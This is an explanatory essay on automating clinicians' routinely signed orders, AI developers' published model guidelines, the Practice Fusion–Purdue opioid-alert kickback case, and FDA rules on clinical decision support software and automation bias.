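A 2025 proposal in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* would automate orders that clinicians almost always sign (96% of the time). Asking for a signature that is nearly certain takes attention the doctor could give to harder decisions.

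Whether to automate these orders depends on the 4% that a doctor would refuse. Suppose software prepares 1,000 orders and a doctor takes 15 seconds to review each one. Automating them saves her 250 minutes, but 40 orders that she would have refused now go through. Automation is worthwhile only if those 40 orders each do less harm, on average, than the loss of about 6 minutes of her time. That could be true of a routine repeat of a cheap test, but it is unlikely to be true of a drug that the patient should have stopped taking.

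Like any acceptance rate, the 96% doesn't show whether the orders are right or whether doctors read them. If doctors aren't reading them, automation removes very little protection, but the hospital should worry more about whether the orders are right than about the time spent signing them. Before automating, it could have someone carefully review a sample of signed orders, or plant some wrong ones and count how many the doctors catch.

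### What AI developers tell their models

The companies that build AI models also influence what the models suggest, through the guidelines they publish for the models' behavior. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks Claude for code may have no interest in learning to write it and can reasonably leave the job to Claude, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their own skills.

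OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, one of which is human agency. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent. Models should serve what people value, within limits OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat a person's instructions as the clearest sign of what that person values.

Both approaches work best when the person relying on the AI also bears the consequences. A busy doctor might, on reflection, be happy to sign prepared orders without reading them, but her patients might object. Both companies also tell their models to avoid harming others, which should count against suggesting a needless test. But the model doesn't control whether a hospital's screen shows its suggestion as a pre-ticked box or a line of text, or whether anyone reads it.

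### When a drug maker pays for the suggestion

The display rule assumes that whoever sets the threshold is weighing the patient's benefits and harms. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that made electronic health records, considered revenue instead. According to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* (2020), the company asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would cause doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, which release the drug over many hours. The drug maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Practice Fusion had promoted the deal as a good return on investment.

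BenefitsPRO's *Electronic health records company played a part in pushing opioids* (2020) describes a harmless-looking pop-up alert that asked about the patient's pain, then listed treatments ranging from a pain-specialist referral to an opioid prescription. MedCity News' *Practice Fusion allegedly weaponized EHRs in kickback scheme* reports, citing court documents, that the alert appeared more than 230 million times between 2016 and 2019. At that volume, the drug maker paid less than half a cent per alert.

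Practice Fusion admitted taking the kickback and agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil cases. The civil settlement also covered allegations about 13 other alerts sponsored by drug companies. The Department of Justice alleged that Practice Fusion had let sponsors choose the guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for when doctors saw it and, in some cases, write its text. The alerts didn't always reflect accepted medical standards.

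The drug maker was Purdue Pharma. According to the Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*, it made the payments between April and December 2016, and the drugs included OxyContin. Purdue later pleaded guilty, which the Department of Justice's *Purdue Pharma LP Pleads Guilty to Federal Felonies* calls the first time a drug company had been found guilty over its dealings with a health records company.

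The Department of Justice says that doctors wrote numerous prescriptions after seeing sponsored alerts, but not how many they would have written anyway. The case is therefore better evidence of what the companies expected the alerts to do than of their actual effect. It also shows why doctors can't be the only safeguard. A doctor could judge whether an opioid suited her patient, but she couldn't tell from the screen that a marketing department had helped choose when the alert appeared.

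The settlement required Practice Fusion to publish documents about its conduct and get an independent organization's approval before using any sponsored alert. These terms applied only to Practice Fusion, so they wouldn't stop another company from tuning an AI model to favor a sponsor's product. That bias would be harder to spot because no single alert would contain it.

### How the FDA treats suggestions

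The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts decision support software that meets four conditions, which the agency interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information and support a health professional's decision, not replace it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

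Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software had to offer a list of options rather than a single recommendation to be exempt. The law firm Frier Levitt notes that critics thought this forced developers to invent options where guidelines pointed to one best treatment. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* explains that the FDA also considered automation bias and urgency when it decided whether software was supporting a professional or directing her.

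In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation. The agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA hasn't changed its reading of the law, so such software may still legally be a device. The agency also hasn't defined "clinically appropriate", so developers have to guess how far the exception extends.

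Automation bias now comes under the condition about independent review. The FDA (2026) expects it to be worse in urgent situations, which leave too little time to consider other information, so software for urgent decisions still counts as a device. For example, the FDA intends to enforce the rules for a program that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours, but not for one that estimates a patient's future risk of it from ordinary records.

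Many tools that increase or reduce ordering fall outside the device rules if they meet the four conditions. The FDA's examples include order sets, warnings about duplicate tests, and prioritized lists of diagnostic tests for a particular patient.

Dropping the requirement to show a list probably removes little protection. Practice Fusion's alert also offered a list, and a list of three tests doesn't help a doctor much if the patient needs none of them. A single recommendation may even be easier to judge, though it also makes it clearer which option the software ranks first.

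The condition about independent review is harder to defend on the evidence. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and what it doesn't know about the patient. This gives a careful doctor something to check, but in the experiments on explanations, people often accepted wrong advice even when shown the reasons for it. A doctor signing orders between outpatients may also have only a few seconds for each one, even though these decisions aren't urgent in the FDA's sense.

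The legal standard is whether developers intend clinicians to review the advice independently, which is easier to establish than whether clinicians actually do. The FDA says in its guidance that developers may in some cases need to test how people use their software. Planting errors in the advice would be the most direct way to test whether clinicians review it, but the guidance is not binding and lets developers choose the test.
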